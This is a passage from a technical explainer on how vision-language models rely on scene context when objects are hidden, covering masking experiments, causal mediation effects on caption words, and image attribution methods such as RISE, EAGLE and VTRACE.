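Hosseini and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the rates are at least 5 times higher on MSCOCO and at least 18 times higher on ImageNet when the cue is present. The MSCOCO figure is correct after rounding. The ImageNet figure holds for four of the models, but their own numbers for Qwen 3.5 give a ratio of about 10. Rounding can also change the ratios substantially when the rate without the cue is close to zero.

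These gaps are close to worst cases, because Hosseini and colleagues tried up to 32 cues for each object and kept the one with the largest effect. That selection would inflate the gap even if all the cues were equally weak, but they report that the gaps are larger than a random baseline would produce. The ImageNet ratios may be higher partly because the comparison photographs were random pictures of other things, whereas on MSCOCO they showed objects of the same broad type, such as other kinds of furniture.

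They also ran a test closer to the masked-river case. In three of the models, they deleted the image patches that covered the object before the encoder processed them. On MSCOCO, Qwen2-VL still said the object was present 35.3% of the time when the misleading cue was in the picture and 15.1% when it wasn't. The figures were 34.8% and 15.1% for Llama 3.2, and 40.0% and 16.4% for LLaVA-v1.6. On completely black pictures, the three models' rates were 5.5%, 4.0% and zero respectively, so the surroundings produced most of the false answers. The pattern of missing patches may also have revealed the object's outline, much as a silhouette mask does.

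Part of the association is already in the encoder. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simple classifier on an encoder's vectors, without a language model, and it also recognised objects less well without their usual surroundings. The average gap was around six points, similar to the full Qwen2-VL's gap on the same pictures.

In these tests, the photographs with and without a cue also differed in other ways. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or more dimly lit than one on a street. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) controlled such differences better by editing the object and keeping the scene. They used an image generator to replace a laptop in an office, for instance, with other objects of similar size that were closely, moderately or barely related to offices. They also replaced some laptops with new laptops to check for flaws introduced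 by editing. The dataset has 18,395 images. They marked the object's location for several VLMs with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and asked the models to name the object. They then added visual noise to the object, the scene or both.

The approximate accuracies, averaged over the models, were:

| Object at the marked place | Object clear (%) | Moderate noise on the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, or new object of the same kind | 80 | 50 |
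| Different object, closely related to the scene | 50 | near 0 |
| Different object, moderately or barely related | 40 | near 0 |

With the same amount of noise on the object, the models named it correctly half the time when it was the usual one for the scene and almost never when it wasn't. The rest of the scene was untouched, so the models were probably naming what such a scene usually contains. Accuracy still fell to almost nothing when a replacement object fitted the scene closely. In an office scene, for example, the models evidently guess "laptop" and not just any piece of office equipment.

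When the object was clear, some of the difference may have arisen because the replacements were harder to recognise or name. Adding noise to the scene helps to separate this effect from that of the surroundings. For objects that barely belonged, accuracy rose steadily as noise hid more of the scene, so the surroundings had caused some of the errors.

Merlo and colleagues also compared the answers of the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model with the name of the scene. When noise covered the object, the model's correct answers were closer in meaning to the scene than its correct answers without noise. They interpret this as the model compensating for a degraded object by relying on its surroundings. Selection would produce the same pattern, because the objects a model can still name through noise are the ones the scene makes easy to guess. The near-zero accuracy on replaced objects is stronger evidence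 that the model relies on the scene.

### A reversed gender ratio

None of these experiments deliberately changed an association between training and testing and then hid the evidence. Cao and colleagues did both. In Flickr30k Entities, a set of photographs whose captions have matching labelled boxes, they counted 9,893 captions with words such as "man" or "boys" and 5,963 with words for women or girls. They then divided the data again to make the imbalance much larger in training and reverse it in testing:

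| | Male | Female | Other | Male share of gendered captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,942 | 1,962 | 14,838 | 82% |
| Testing | 481 | 2,034 | 500 | 19% |

The shares are almost those of the river example. Cao and colleagues trained BLIP on this data, along with two versions that had extra training to make words depend more on the image. One of these, BLIP+TE, uses the total effect of masking a region, and the other, BLIP+NDE, uses the natural direct effect. All three captioned the 2,034 test pictures of women and girls, both as they were and with masks. In the masked examples that Cao and colleagues print, the mask covers the woman or girl. They counted a caption as an error if it described her as male:

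| Model | Errors on original pictures | Errors on masked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 283 (13.91%) | 778 (38.25%) |
| BLIP+TE | 284 (13.96%) | 694 (34.12%) |
| BLIP+NDE | 270 (13.27%) | 697 (34.27%) |

Whether these differences mean much depends on how far two error rates would differ by chance on samples of this size. The standard error of the difference between two rates, each from n pictures and with an average of p, is

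$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

Dividing the observed difference by this gives z, and a value above about 1.96 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With n = 2,034:

| Comparison | Difference in errors | z |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, masked and original | 495 more when masked | 17.7 |
| Original pictures, BLIP+TE and BLIP | 1 more | 0.05 |
| Original pictures, BLIP+NDE and BLIP | 13 fewer | 0.6 |
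| Masked pictures, BLIP+TE and BLIP | 84 fewer | 2.7 |
| Masked pictures, BLIP+NDE and BLIP | 81 fewer | 2.6 |
| Masked pictures, BLIP+TE and BLIP+NDE | 3 fewer with TE | 0.1 |

Masking clearly raises the error, and both retrained versions make fewer errors than BLIP on masked pictures. Cao and colleagues also cite BLIP+NDE's lower error on the original pictures as evidence that it copes better with biased data, but a difference of 13 errors out of 2,034 is well within sampling error. Because all the models captioned the same pictures, a paired test, which uses the pictures where two models' results differ, could detect smaller differences. That test requires results for each picture, but the published counts are only totals. The sampling error calculation also leaves out any variation between training runs.

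The retrained versions may have a lower gender error on masked pictures because they mention fewer people, since a caption that mentions no person can't be an error under this definition. For a masked girl on a bicycle, BLIP described a man standing next to a bicycle, and BLIP+TE described a bicycle leaning against a wall. Leaving out the hidden person was the purpose of the extra training and is correct under the visible-only standard, but it doesn't show that the retrained versions are better at telling women from men.

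For the same reason, BLIP's 38% isn't comparable with the 80% in the river example, where the model had to choose between two answers. BLIP could leave out gender by writing "a person" or describing only the bicycle. The error rate among captions that gave a gender would be more informative, but Cao and colleagues don't report how many captions did.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the shift either. After BLIP was trained on mostly male captions, hiding the person added 24.3 points to its error. A version trained on equal numbers of male and female captions might also describe many hidden women as men. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the 778 errors the 5-to-1 ratio caused. It would also help to know how often BLIP called the 481 men and boys in the test set female, which should be much rarer if the ratio is responsible.

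The 13.91% on the original pictures differs from the idealised calculation, in which a shift does not reduce accuracy when the picture is clear. Some of these women may have been small, blurred or facing away, so that evidence was partly missing even in the original picture. In other cases the association may have outweighed visible evidence, as it did in many of the edited pictures of logos and animals.

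Moving a model to a different dataset doesn't always increase this sort of error. Cao and colleagues also tested a BLIP2 model trained on MSCOCO, using masked pictures from Flickr30k Entities. It named the hidden phrase in 6.37% of captions, compared with 8.01% for a BLIP2 trained on Flickr30k Entities. The score counts only the phrase used in the human caption. A model trained on other captions may be less likely to choose the same words, so it may have made wrong guesses that weren't counted.

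### When a guess from context is reasonable

The surrounding scene is often good evidence, so models shouldn't ignore it. People use it constantly. Merlo and colleagues review research showing that expectations about a scene strongly influence how people recognise objects, and that people have more trouble processing objects that don't belong in it. They also cite a study in which the scene affected people's descriptions of ambiguous shapes more than it affected those of VLMs.

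In the tests by Hosseini and colleagues, the contextual cues that led models to report absent objects also helped them recognise real ones. On MSCOCO, the models recognised between 88.0% and 96.9% of objects when the strongest cue was present and between 67.6% and 86.4% when it was absent. In the edited scenes, context let the models name half of the original objects correctly despite the noise.

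Weakening this dependence can also make a model miss objects that are really there. When Hosseini and colleagues had LLaVA describe the main objects in a picture before answering, its hallucination rate in the presence of misleading cues fell from 12.5% to 5.6%. But its accuracy in recognising real objects without their usual surroundings also fell, from 85.2% to 72.0%. The added step had mostly made LLaVA less likely to answer "yes".

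Using the scene to guess at a blurred or covered object is reasonable only if the learned association also holds for the pictures at hand. Suppose a model relies on an outdated association and estimates an 80% chance of a man by the river, when the true chance is 20%. Under the rule for doubtful details, an 80% chance means the model should name him unless a false mention does more than four times as much harm as a correct one does good. A 20% chance means it should name him only if the harm is less than a quarter of the good. If the harm falls between those two limits, the model follows the rule correctly but names the man when it shouldn't.

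A model usually can't tell from one picture that its associations are out of date. Developers may not notice either if they test it on pictures from the same source as the training data, because most of its guesses will then be right. Biten and colleagues point out that collecting more pictures from the same source doesn't help, since the new pictures contain the same associations. Developers can look for the problem by testing on unusual combinations, or by checking how often things appear together in the pictures users send.

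Partial abstention also suits guesses from context. In one masked picture from the gender experiment, a horse is jumping over an obstacle and the mask hides its rider. The scene is good evidence that someone is riding the horse, but very weak evidence of whether the rider is a man or a woman. BLIP wrote "A man in a suit is riding a horse," but the rider was a woman. "A person riding a horse" would have kept the part of the guess that the scene supports.

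## Measuring what the image contributes to a word

A caption doesn't show where its words came from. When BLIP described the hidden rider as "a man", it could have relied on the horse, the obstacle or how often captions begin with "A man". A researcher can measure how much one part of a picture contributed to a word by altering that part, running the model again and comparing the word's probability in the two runs.

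In Cao and colleagues' causal graph, the image can affect the probability of the next word directly or through the prefix. In the second case, the prefix is a mediator, meaning it passes on part of the image's effect.

Let I be the original image and I\* the altered one, and let M_I and M_I\* be the prefixes that the model writes for them. Y(I, M_I\*) is then the probability of the word when the model receives the original image together with the prefix it wrote for the altered one. Three differences describe what the alteration does:

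$$\text{TE} = Y(I, M_I) - Y(I^*, M_{I^*})$$

$$\text{NDE} = Y(I, M_{I^*}) - Y(I^*, M_{I^*})$$

$$\text{TIE} = Y(I, M_I) - Y(I, M_{I^*})$$

In the total effect (TE), both the image and the prefix change. In the natural direct effect (NDE), only the image changes, while the prefix stays as the model wrote it for the altered image. In the total indirect effect (TIE), only the prefix changes, while the model receives the original image. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the term they share cancels:

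$$\text{NDE} + \text{TIE} = Y(I, M_{I^*}) - Y(I^*, M_{I^*}) + Y(I, M_I) - Y(I, M_{I^*}) = \text{TE}$$

### The black poodle

One of the photographs that Cao and colleagues use shows a man in a yellow shirt training a black poodle. With the dog masked, their example caption becomes "A man in a yellow shirt is stretching in a field." To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose instead that the caption of the masked picture begins "A man in a yellow shirt next to a". The probabilities here are invented:

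| Image | Prefix ends in | Probability of "black poodle" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "training a" | 0.60 |
| Original | "next to a" | 0.30 |
| Masked | "next to a" | 0.05 |

The total effect is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the phrase depends heavily on the part of the picture showing the dog. Hiding the dog would almost remove the phrase from the caption.

When the preceding words stay the same, showing the model the dog raises the probability of "black poodle" from 0.05 to 0.30. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. This is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on how the sentence began.

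The indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The visible dog led the model to write "training a", and those words make "dog" a likely continuation. More than half of the total effect therefore comes through the model's earlier wording. Even if "training" had been a mistake, it would have pushed the model towards naming an animal.

None of these numbers measures how often the model names a dog hidden by the mask. If the probabilities were 0.95 with the original picture and 0.40 with the masked one, the total effect would still be 0.55, but the model would be eight times as likely as before to name the hidden poodle.

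Another difficulty in the real example is that "black poodle" doesn't fit naturally anywhere in "A man in a yellow shirt is stretching in a field." Cao and colleagues, who turn these effects into training losses, therefore average over every position in that caption, including ones where the phrase would be ungrammatical. Both terms of their direct effect use the same positions, so the awkward grammar largely cancels out. Their total effect compares that average with the phrase in its proper place in the original caption, so part of the difference comes from grammar.

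### The same total, divided differently

The direct share also depends on the scale. In probabilities, it is 0.25 out of 0.55, or 45%. Training losses use logarithms, and on that scale the total effect is ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48 and the direct effect is ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79, or 72%. Both figures are correct. They differ because seeing the dog multiplies the probability by six and the better prefix then only doubles it, but the doubling adds more probability because it starts from 0.30 instead of 0.05.

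The total effect can also be divided using a fourth combination, the masked picture with the original prefix. Suppose this combination gives "black poodle" a probability of 0.15. With the original prefix held fixed, the direct effect is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. The indirect effect, measured on the masked picture, is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. These also add up to 0.55. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out both versions. They differ because the picture and the wording reinforce each other. The words "training a" add 0.30 to the probability when the dog is visible and only 0.10 when it isn't.

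The names of these effects can be confusing. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the "pure direct effect" and the "total indirect effect" in 1992 and showed that they add up to the total effect. They asked questions such as how much of the effect of giving up smoking on heart attacks bypasses high blood pressure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later renamed the pure direct effect "natural". *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) also defines a natural indirect effect, which is the smaller figure of 0.10 in the poodle example. Adding it to the natural direct effect of 0.25 gives only 0.35. Pearl shows that the two natural effects add up to the total in linear models, but a language model isn't linear.

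"Direct" also means only that the effect did not pass through the mediator the researcher chose. If the mediator is the written words, anything that happens inside the network counts as direct. *CausalPrune* (2026) uses a finer mediator, the internal vectors of other tokens. It measures how much one image patch affects the output by itself and how much by changing those vectors. By that measure, most of the poodle's direct effect of 0.25 could be indirect.

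### Experiments that change only the prefix

In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) kept the picture fixed and changed the text before the answer. They asked VLMs questions about photographs, first with each question on its own and then in a conversation that already contained a false description of the photograph. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 answered 71.24% of the questions correctly on their own but only 14.96% after the false description. GPT-4V's accuracy fell less, from 60.49% to 52.00%, and some of its answers corrected the description.

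Those false descriptions directly contradicted the right answer. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler change by having a model continue either a plain opening or one with extra descriptive words but no extra objects. With the descriptive opening, the share of continuations that named an absent object rose from 20.00% to 31.67%, even at matched length. The share of object mentions that were false hardly changed, from 23.70% to 24.10%. The descriptive opening may therefore have led the model to mention more objects, or spread the errors over more captions, without making each mention less reliable.

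Neither experiment measures how much of a picture's effect passes through the prefix, because the researchers chose the prefixes themselves. Pearl calls effects measured this way "controlled". Measuring a natural effect requires the prefix that the model writes for that picture.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about causes into three levels. His examples have close counterparts in captioning:

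| Level | Pearl's example | A question about a captioning model |
|---|---|---|
| Association, P(y \| x) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | How often do captions say "poodle" when the picture shows a man in a field? |
| Intervention, P(y \| do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? | If we mask the dog in a thousand pictures, how much less often do the captions say "poodle"? |
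| Counterfactual, P(y_x \| x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | This caption says "black poodle". Would it have done so with the dog masked? |

"do(x)" means that someone sets x to a value rather than just observing it. The last expression is the probability of y if x had been the case, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Captions of unedited pictures can show that the word "man" appears more often when the picture contains a river, but they can't show whether the river caused the word. Masking the dog in a thousand pictures gives the average effect on the captions, which isn't enough to tell whether one particular caption would have changed.

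Experiments alone cannot answer questions at the counterfactual level about people. As Pearl notes, nobody can take patients who have had a drug and see how they would have done without it. He adds that answering such questions requires equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. For a captioning model, the program and its weights provide all of these equations. A researcher can run the model on the same photograph with and without the mask, and the model will not have changed between runs.

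The natural direct effect shows how large this advantage is. Pearl describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. Measuring the drug's natural direct effect would require every treated patient to take exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. Learning that amount requires testing the same patient with and without the drug, which is rarely possible. With two separate groups, researchers must assume something they can't observe: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the amount of aspirin a person would take untreated is unrelated to how that person would respond to the drug at any given dose of aspirin.

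The same measurement on a captioning model takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the masked picture, save the prefix and read off the probability of "black poodle".
2. Give the model the original picture with the saved prefix.
3. Read off the probability again and subtract the first one.

If the model samples its words at random, the saved prefix is only one of many it could have written, so the researcher should average over several prefixes. This takes more computation but doesn't require any assumption about an unseen patient.

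### What the numbers say about the scene

These calculations explain the model's choice of words, not the scene in the photograph. Masking the poodle leaves the man in the pose he took because the poodle was there. Without the dog, he might have been sitting down or not in the field at all. Running the model can't show which, because masking leaves every other pixel unchanged. Similarly, a large effect of the river's pixels on the word "man" would show that BLIP uses rivers to predict the word, not that rivers attract men.

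The results are narrow even as claims about the model. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply Pearl's levels to research on the inner workings of language models. They argue that a successful counterfactual test supports a claim about that one run and doesn't carry over to other inputs without further assumptions. The 0.55 for "black poodle" therefore applies only to one photograph and one mask. A claim that the model generally relies on the part of the image showing a dog to name it would need tests on many photographs.

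Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims about a model remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a simple edit to the pixels. They are concerned with changes that nobody has observed, but someone who masks a dog and reruns the model has observed that change. The uncertain step is inferring from the model's output with a black patch over the dog how it would describe the same scene without a dog.

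### Four meanings of "counterfactually explainable"

Cao and colleagues say that their training makes captioning models "counterfactually explainable". People use such phrases for at least four different properties, each with its own test:

| Property | How to test it on the poodle caption |
|---|---|
| The words trace back to regions | Hide one region at a time. Hiding the dog should lower the probability of "black poodle" the most. |
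| Some change would alter the caption | Search for a small edit that does so, such as a white coat that turns "black poodle" into "white poodle". |
| The captions follow the picture | Replace the dog with a ball. The new caption should mention no poodle. |
| The stated reasons hold up | If the model says it wrote "poodle" because of the curly coat, make the coat smooth and see whether "poodle" disappears. |

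Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods work by removing parts of the input. They connect this with what psychologists call subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge whether something mattered by imagining the situation without it.

A model can write captions that follow the picture without every phrase tracing back to the right region. BLIP+TE, which had extra training with the total effect, is an example. Its caption for the masked girl on a bicycle followed the picture, but when Cao and colleagues checked which region of a photograph contributed most to the phrase "little girl", it was not the region with the girl.

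BLIP's man by the river may be the reverse case. If hiding the river made "man" disappear from the caption, we could clearly trace the word to that region, but the caption would still be wrong because there is no man in the picture.

An edit can also change an output without supporting the reasons given for it. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, cites a study in which university staff received job applications that were identical except for the name, "John" or "Jennifer", and were more likely to favour John. The name explains the difference. The experiment would rule out the explanation of anyone who said they preferred John for his qualifications, since both applications listed the same ones. A captioning model could likewise change "poodle" to "terrier" when an edit removes the dog's collar, yet generate an explanation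 that cites the coat.

You can hide regions of a picture or search for edits to it with any model, and this may produce a useful explanation even if the model describes pictures badly. Captions that follow the picture are a sign of a better model, but they don't tell a reader why a particular word appeared, so hallucinating less doesn't make a model "explainable".

### What goes in place of the hidden part

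All the effects compare the original with an altered image, so they depend on what the researcher puts into the altered region. The following probabilities are invented, apart from the black patch's place in the earlier example, and all start from 0.60 for the original:

| The dog's region now shows | Question | Probability of "black poodle" | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A black patch | What if the model couldn't see this region? | 0.05 | 0.55 |
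| A blurred dog | What if only its rough shape and colour showed? | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Grass | What if no dog were there? | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| A brown poodle | What if the dog were brown? | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Blurring the dog has a small effect because a dark blur with four legs still looks like a dog, so this result doesn't show that the dog matters little. The brown poodle has almost as large an effect as the grass, but only because it makes "black" unlikely. The probability of "poodle" may not have changed, and measuring the two words separately would show whether it did.

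A black patch can also cause what researchers call missingness bias, in which the model reacts to the patch itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) tested image classifiers on photographs with 75 small squares removed. When the squares were black, the older classifier ResNet-50 tended to predict "crossword" or "jigsaw puzzle". A vision transformer can leave out the tokens for those squares, and its prediction either stayed the same or changed to one that fit what remained. A captioner that describes black screens where two women were sitting shows a similar bias. The fall in the probability of "women" then reflects both the removal of the women and the addition of something that looks like a screen.

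Every alternative also has drawbacks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends blurring or inpainting but warns that the choice of blur or inpainting program matters and may create new problems. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), which studies models that control robots, replaces the vector of an image patch with the average vector from the training data. This keeps the input within the range of the training data, but an average of many patches may not resemble any real one.

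Covert and colleagues argue that the only approach consistent with the ordinary rules of probability is to average the model's output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, given the rest of the picture. For the man in the yellow shirt, many plausible fillings would include a dog, since he is posed as if training one. "Black poodle" would therefore keep some of its probability, and the measured effect would be smaller than if grass filled the gap. The average measures how much the region adds to what the rest of the scene already suggests. The grass filling is needed to test whether the model would describe a poodle in an empty field.

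Inpainted comparisons can also give odd results when used to study a model's internals. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares pictures containing an object with inpainted versions that lack it, and moves internal activations from one run to the other to find which components account for the object's effect. A handful accounted for nearly all of it. But many of the measured contributions were negative, especially in the model InternVL, which suggests that some activations from one picture don't work with those from the other.

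In a real VLM, the choice of comparison can greatly change the picture's measured effect. In *CONCOR*'s main test, Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 multiple-choice questions with one object that was in the picture and four that weren't. They kept the text fixed and measured how much each object's score differed between the normal run and a comparison run, so the differences are direct effects on the model's scores. When the comparison used a distorted picture, the score difference favoured the true object over the absent ones on only 41.6% of questions. The figure rose to 74.7% and 98.3% in two other comparisons, which altered the vectors that the model had computed from the picture. Going by the first result, the picture usually helps the wrong objects more than the right one, while going by the last, it almost always helps the right one.

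## Which region a word depends on

To calculate an effect like the 0.55 for "black poodle", a researcher must first choose which region to hide. Attribution instead gives every region of the picture a score for how much a particular word depended on it. The scores usually appear as a heat map over the photograph.

The simplest method is to slide a grey square across the picture. You cover the top left corner, run the model and record how far the probability of "poodle" falls, then move the square a few pixels and repeat. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the model.

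A single patch can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a photograph has a poodle in each of two quarters, a man in the third and grass in the fourth. The probability of "poodle" (invented here) depends on what the model can see:

| Visible | Probability of "poodle" |
|---|---|
| At least one poodle | 0.60 |
| The man but no poodle | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

Hiding any one quarter leaves at least one poodle in view, so the word's probability stays at 0.60. The sliding patch therefore gives all four quarters a score of zero, although the word depends on the poodles.

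### Random masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides many regions at once. It draws a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, switches each cell on or off at random, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the picture and shifts it by a random amount. It then multiplies the picture by this mask, which darkens the cells that are off, and runs the model. After N masks, the score of a pixel λ is

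$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{\sum_{i} M_i(\lambda)\, p_i}{N\, m}$$

Here p_i is the word's probability for the picture under mask i, M_i(λ) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it hides it, and m is the share of masks in which a pixel is visible. The score is therefore the word's average probability when pixel λ is visible.

With four quarters there are only 16 masks, and each quarter is visible in eight of them. Every mask that shows the first poodle gives 0.60, so that quarter scores 0.60, and so does the second poodle's. Of the eight masks that show the man, six also show a poodle:

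$$S(\text{man}) = \frac{6\times 0.60 + 2\times 0.10}{8} = 0.475 \qquad S(\text{grass}) = \frac{6\times 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.02}{8} = 0.465$$

The poodles now stand out, but the grass still scores 0.465 even though it has no effect on the word, because a poodle is usually visible at the same time. To measure a quarter's effect, you have to subtract from its score the word's average probability when that quarter is hidden. This gives 0.27 for each poodle, 0.02 for the man and zero for the grass.

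Real pictures need thousands of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one image classifier and 8,000 for another, and some of their maps were still noisy.

### Holding the prefix fixed

For captions, Petsiuk and colleagues give the model the same partial sentence with every masked copy of the picture and record the probability of the next word. In their example, a model captioned a photograph "A horse and carriage on a city street." The map for "carriage" uses the prefix "A horse and". They also made a map for "white", a word the model had not written.

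Without a fixed prefix, the model might caption a masked copy "A man standing in a field", which has no natural place for "poodle". Fixing the prefix, however, makes the map leave out the indirect effect through those words. For the black poodle, the map would capture 0.45 of the total effect of 0.55 and miss the 0.10 that came through the words "training a".

The result also differs from the natural direct effect, which uses the prefix written for the masked picture. To find the indirect part, someone can make a second map for "training", a word that probably depends on the dog too.

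### Testing a map by deletion and insertion

People can't reliably mark which part of a photograph a model depends on, because the model may use something a person wouldn't. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road under it. A map that highlights the road would be correct, but it would fail a test that checks for overlap with a box around the car.

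Two proposed tests use only the model to evaluate a map that scores each pixel's importance to a word. The deletion test removes pixels from highest score to lowest and plots the word's probability. A good map makes the probability fall early, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with the whole picture hidden or blurred and restores pixels in the same order. A good map then makes the probability rise early, so the area is large.

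For the four quarters, a map that ranks the poodles first and one that ranks them last give these deletion curves:

| Quarters removed | Poodle, poodle, man, grass | Grass, man, poodle, poodle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The area is the step width, 0.25, times the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values. The good map scores 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.35 + 0.06 + 0.02) = 0.26, and the bad one scores 0.53. With insertion, the two scores swap.

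Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet-50. One of them, LIME, switches regions on and off and fits a linear model to the results. Another, Grad-CAM, uses the classifier's internal gradients.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
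| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

These scores are for classification. For captions, they show maps for a single photograph and give no scores. (Cao and colleagues used another removal-based method, CXPlain, to test their retrained captioner.)

A map can score well even when the word is wrong. If BLIP writes "man" because it sees a river, a map that highlights the river should score well. The tests also use only the order of the regions, so a map that rates the man almost as high as the poodles would score as well as one that rates him at almost nothing.

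The result also depends on what fills the hidden regions. If the first region restored to a plain canvas is oval, a classifier may label it a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore started the insertion test from a blurred picture, which raised every method's score. They didn't use blurring in the deletion test, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

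### Searching for a small sufficient set

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, adapted removal to current VLMs with a method called EAGLE. It divides the picture into about 64 irregular regions that follow visible edges, then looks for a small set S that is enough to produce the chosen word and whose removal prevents it. For one word, the score of a set is

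$$F(S) = \underbrace{p(\text{word}\mid S)}_{\text{sufficiency}} + \underbrace{1 - p(\text{word}\mid V\setminus S)}_{\text{necessity}}$$

V is the whole picture, and V \ S is the picture without the set S. The prefix again stays fixed. EAGLE scores a phrase or sentence by adding up the scores of its tokens.

In the picture with two poodles, one poodle alone scores 0.60 for sufficiency and 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 for necessity, a total of 1.00. The man alone scores 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, so EAGLE picks a poodle first. Adding the second poodle raises the total to 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50, while adding the man would leave it at 1.00. EAGLE keeps adding the region that raises the total most until it has ranked all the regions. For 64 regions, this greedy search needs only 64 × 65/2 = 2,080 comparisons, whereas checking every possible set would take far too long.

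Chen and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and InternVL3.5, using MSCOCO photographs for captioning. These results are for single object words in captions by the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++ use gradients, and TAM uses the model's internal activations.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Peak inside the object's box (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
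| LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 | 0.477 | 22 | 24.5 |
| iGOS++ | 0.482 | 0.348 | 67 | 53.1 |
| TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 54 | 4.9 |
| EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 78 | 435.6 |

EAGLE leads on the insertion and deletion tests partly because it searches for an order of regions that will score well on them. Its sufficiency term is the probability that the insertion test measures, and its necessity term is based on the probability that the deletion test measures. The check against object boxes is more independent, and EAGLE leads there too, though its lead over iGOS++ is smaller. But a map scores well on that check by pointing at the named object, which isn't quite the same as showing what the model relied on.

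EAGLE also tries to separate visual evidence from language prior, meaning what the model would write from the text alone. It reveals the regions in ranked order and follows the word's probability. A word such as "of" should stay at about the same level whatever is visible, while "poodle" should rise. The influence score adds up how far the probability stands above its lowest value at each step:

$$I = \sum_{r}\left(p_r - \min_j p_j\right)$$

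If a word's probabilities over four steps are 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, its score is 2.1. If they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, its score is 0.7. But the algorithm printed in the same paper measures how far the probability falls below its highest value, which swaps the two scores. Both versions give zero for a word whose probability is constant.

Both versions also start counting after the first region is visible. In the four-quarter picture, one visible poodle brings the word "poodle" to 0.60, where it stays, so the word would score zero and count as language prior. This should happen less often with 64 small regions, and including the empty picture would fix it.

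Fixing the prefix can also hide the picture's influence on a word. After "A man sitting on a", the probability of "bench" may stay about the same whichever parts of the picture are shown. EAGLE would then attribute "bench" to the language prior, even if the model wrote "sitting" because of the picture.

### Evidence that passes through written reasoning

The indirect route gets longer when a VLM writes out its reasoning before it answers. It may generate the words "wearing" and "badge" from the part of the image showing an officer's cap, then base its answer mostly on those words. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, a method for following these paths backwards.

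VTRACE estimates how much each token contributed to each later one, using attention weights and the vectors that attention passes on. It puts these estimates in a matrix Ŵ. Squaring the matrix gives the contributions that pass through one token in between, cubing it gives those that pass through two, and so on. The sum over all paths has a simple form:

$$R = \hat W + \hat W^2 + \hat W^3 + \dots = (\mathbf I - \hat W)^{-1} - \mathbf I$$

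Suppose a patch of the cap contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.6 to the word "badge", and "badge" contributes 0.5 to the answer. The patch's total contribution is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, so three quarters of it comes through "badge". In the published example, Yuan and colleagues ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches when they counted only direct contributions, 51st when they followed the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all paths.

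The VTRACE paper compared its method with seven others on six sets of visual reasoning questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, with only image regions removed, VTRACE averaged 0.64 on insertion and 0.34 on deletion. Taking the best of the other methods on each set gives averages of 0.59 and 0.37. Leaving out the multi-step paths made VTRACE worse on both tests. The paper rescaled the curves to run between 0 and 1, so these figures aren't comparable with EAGLE's.

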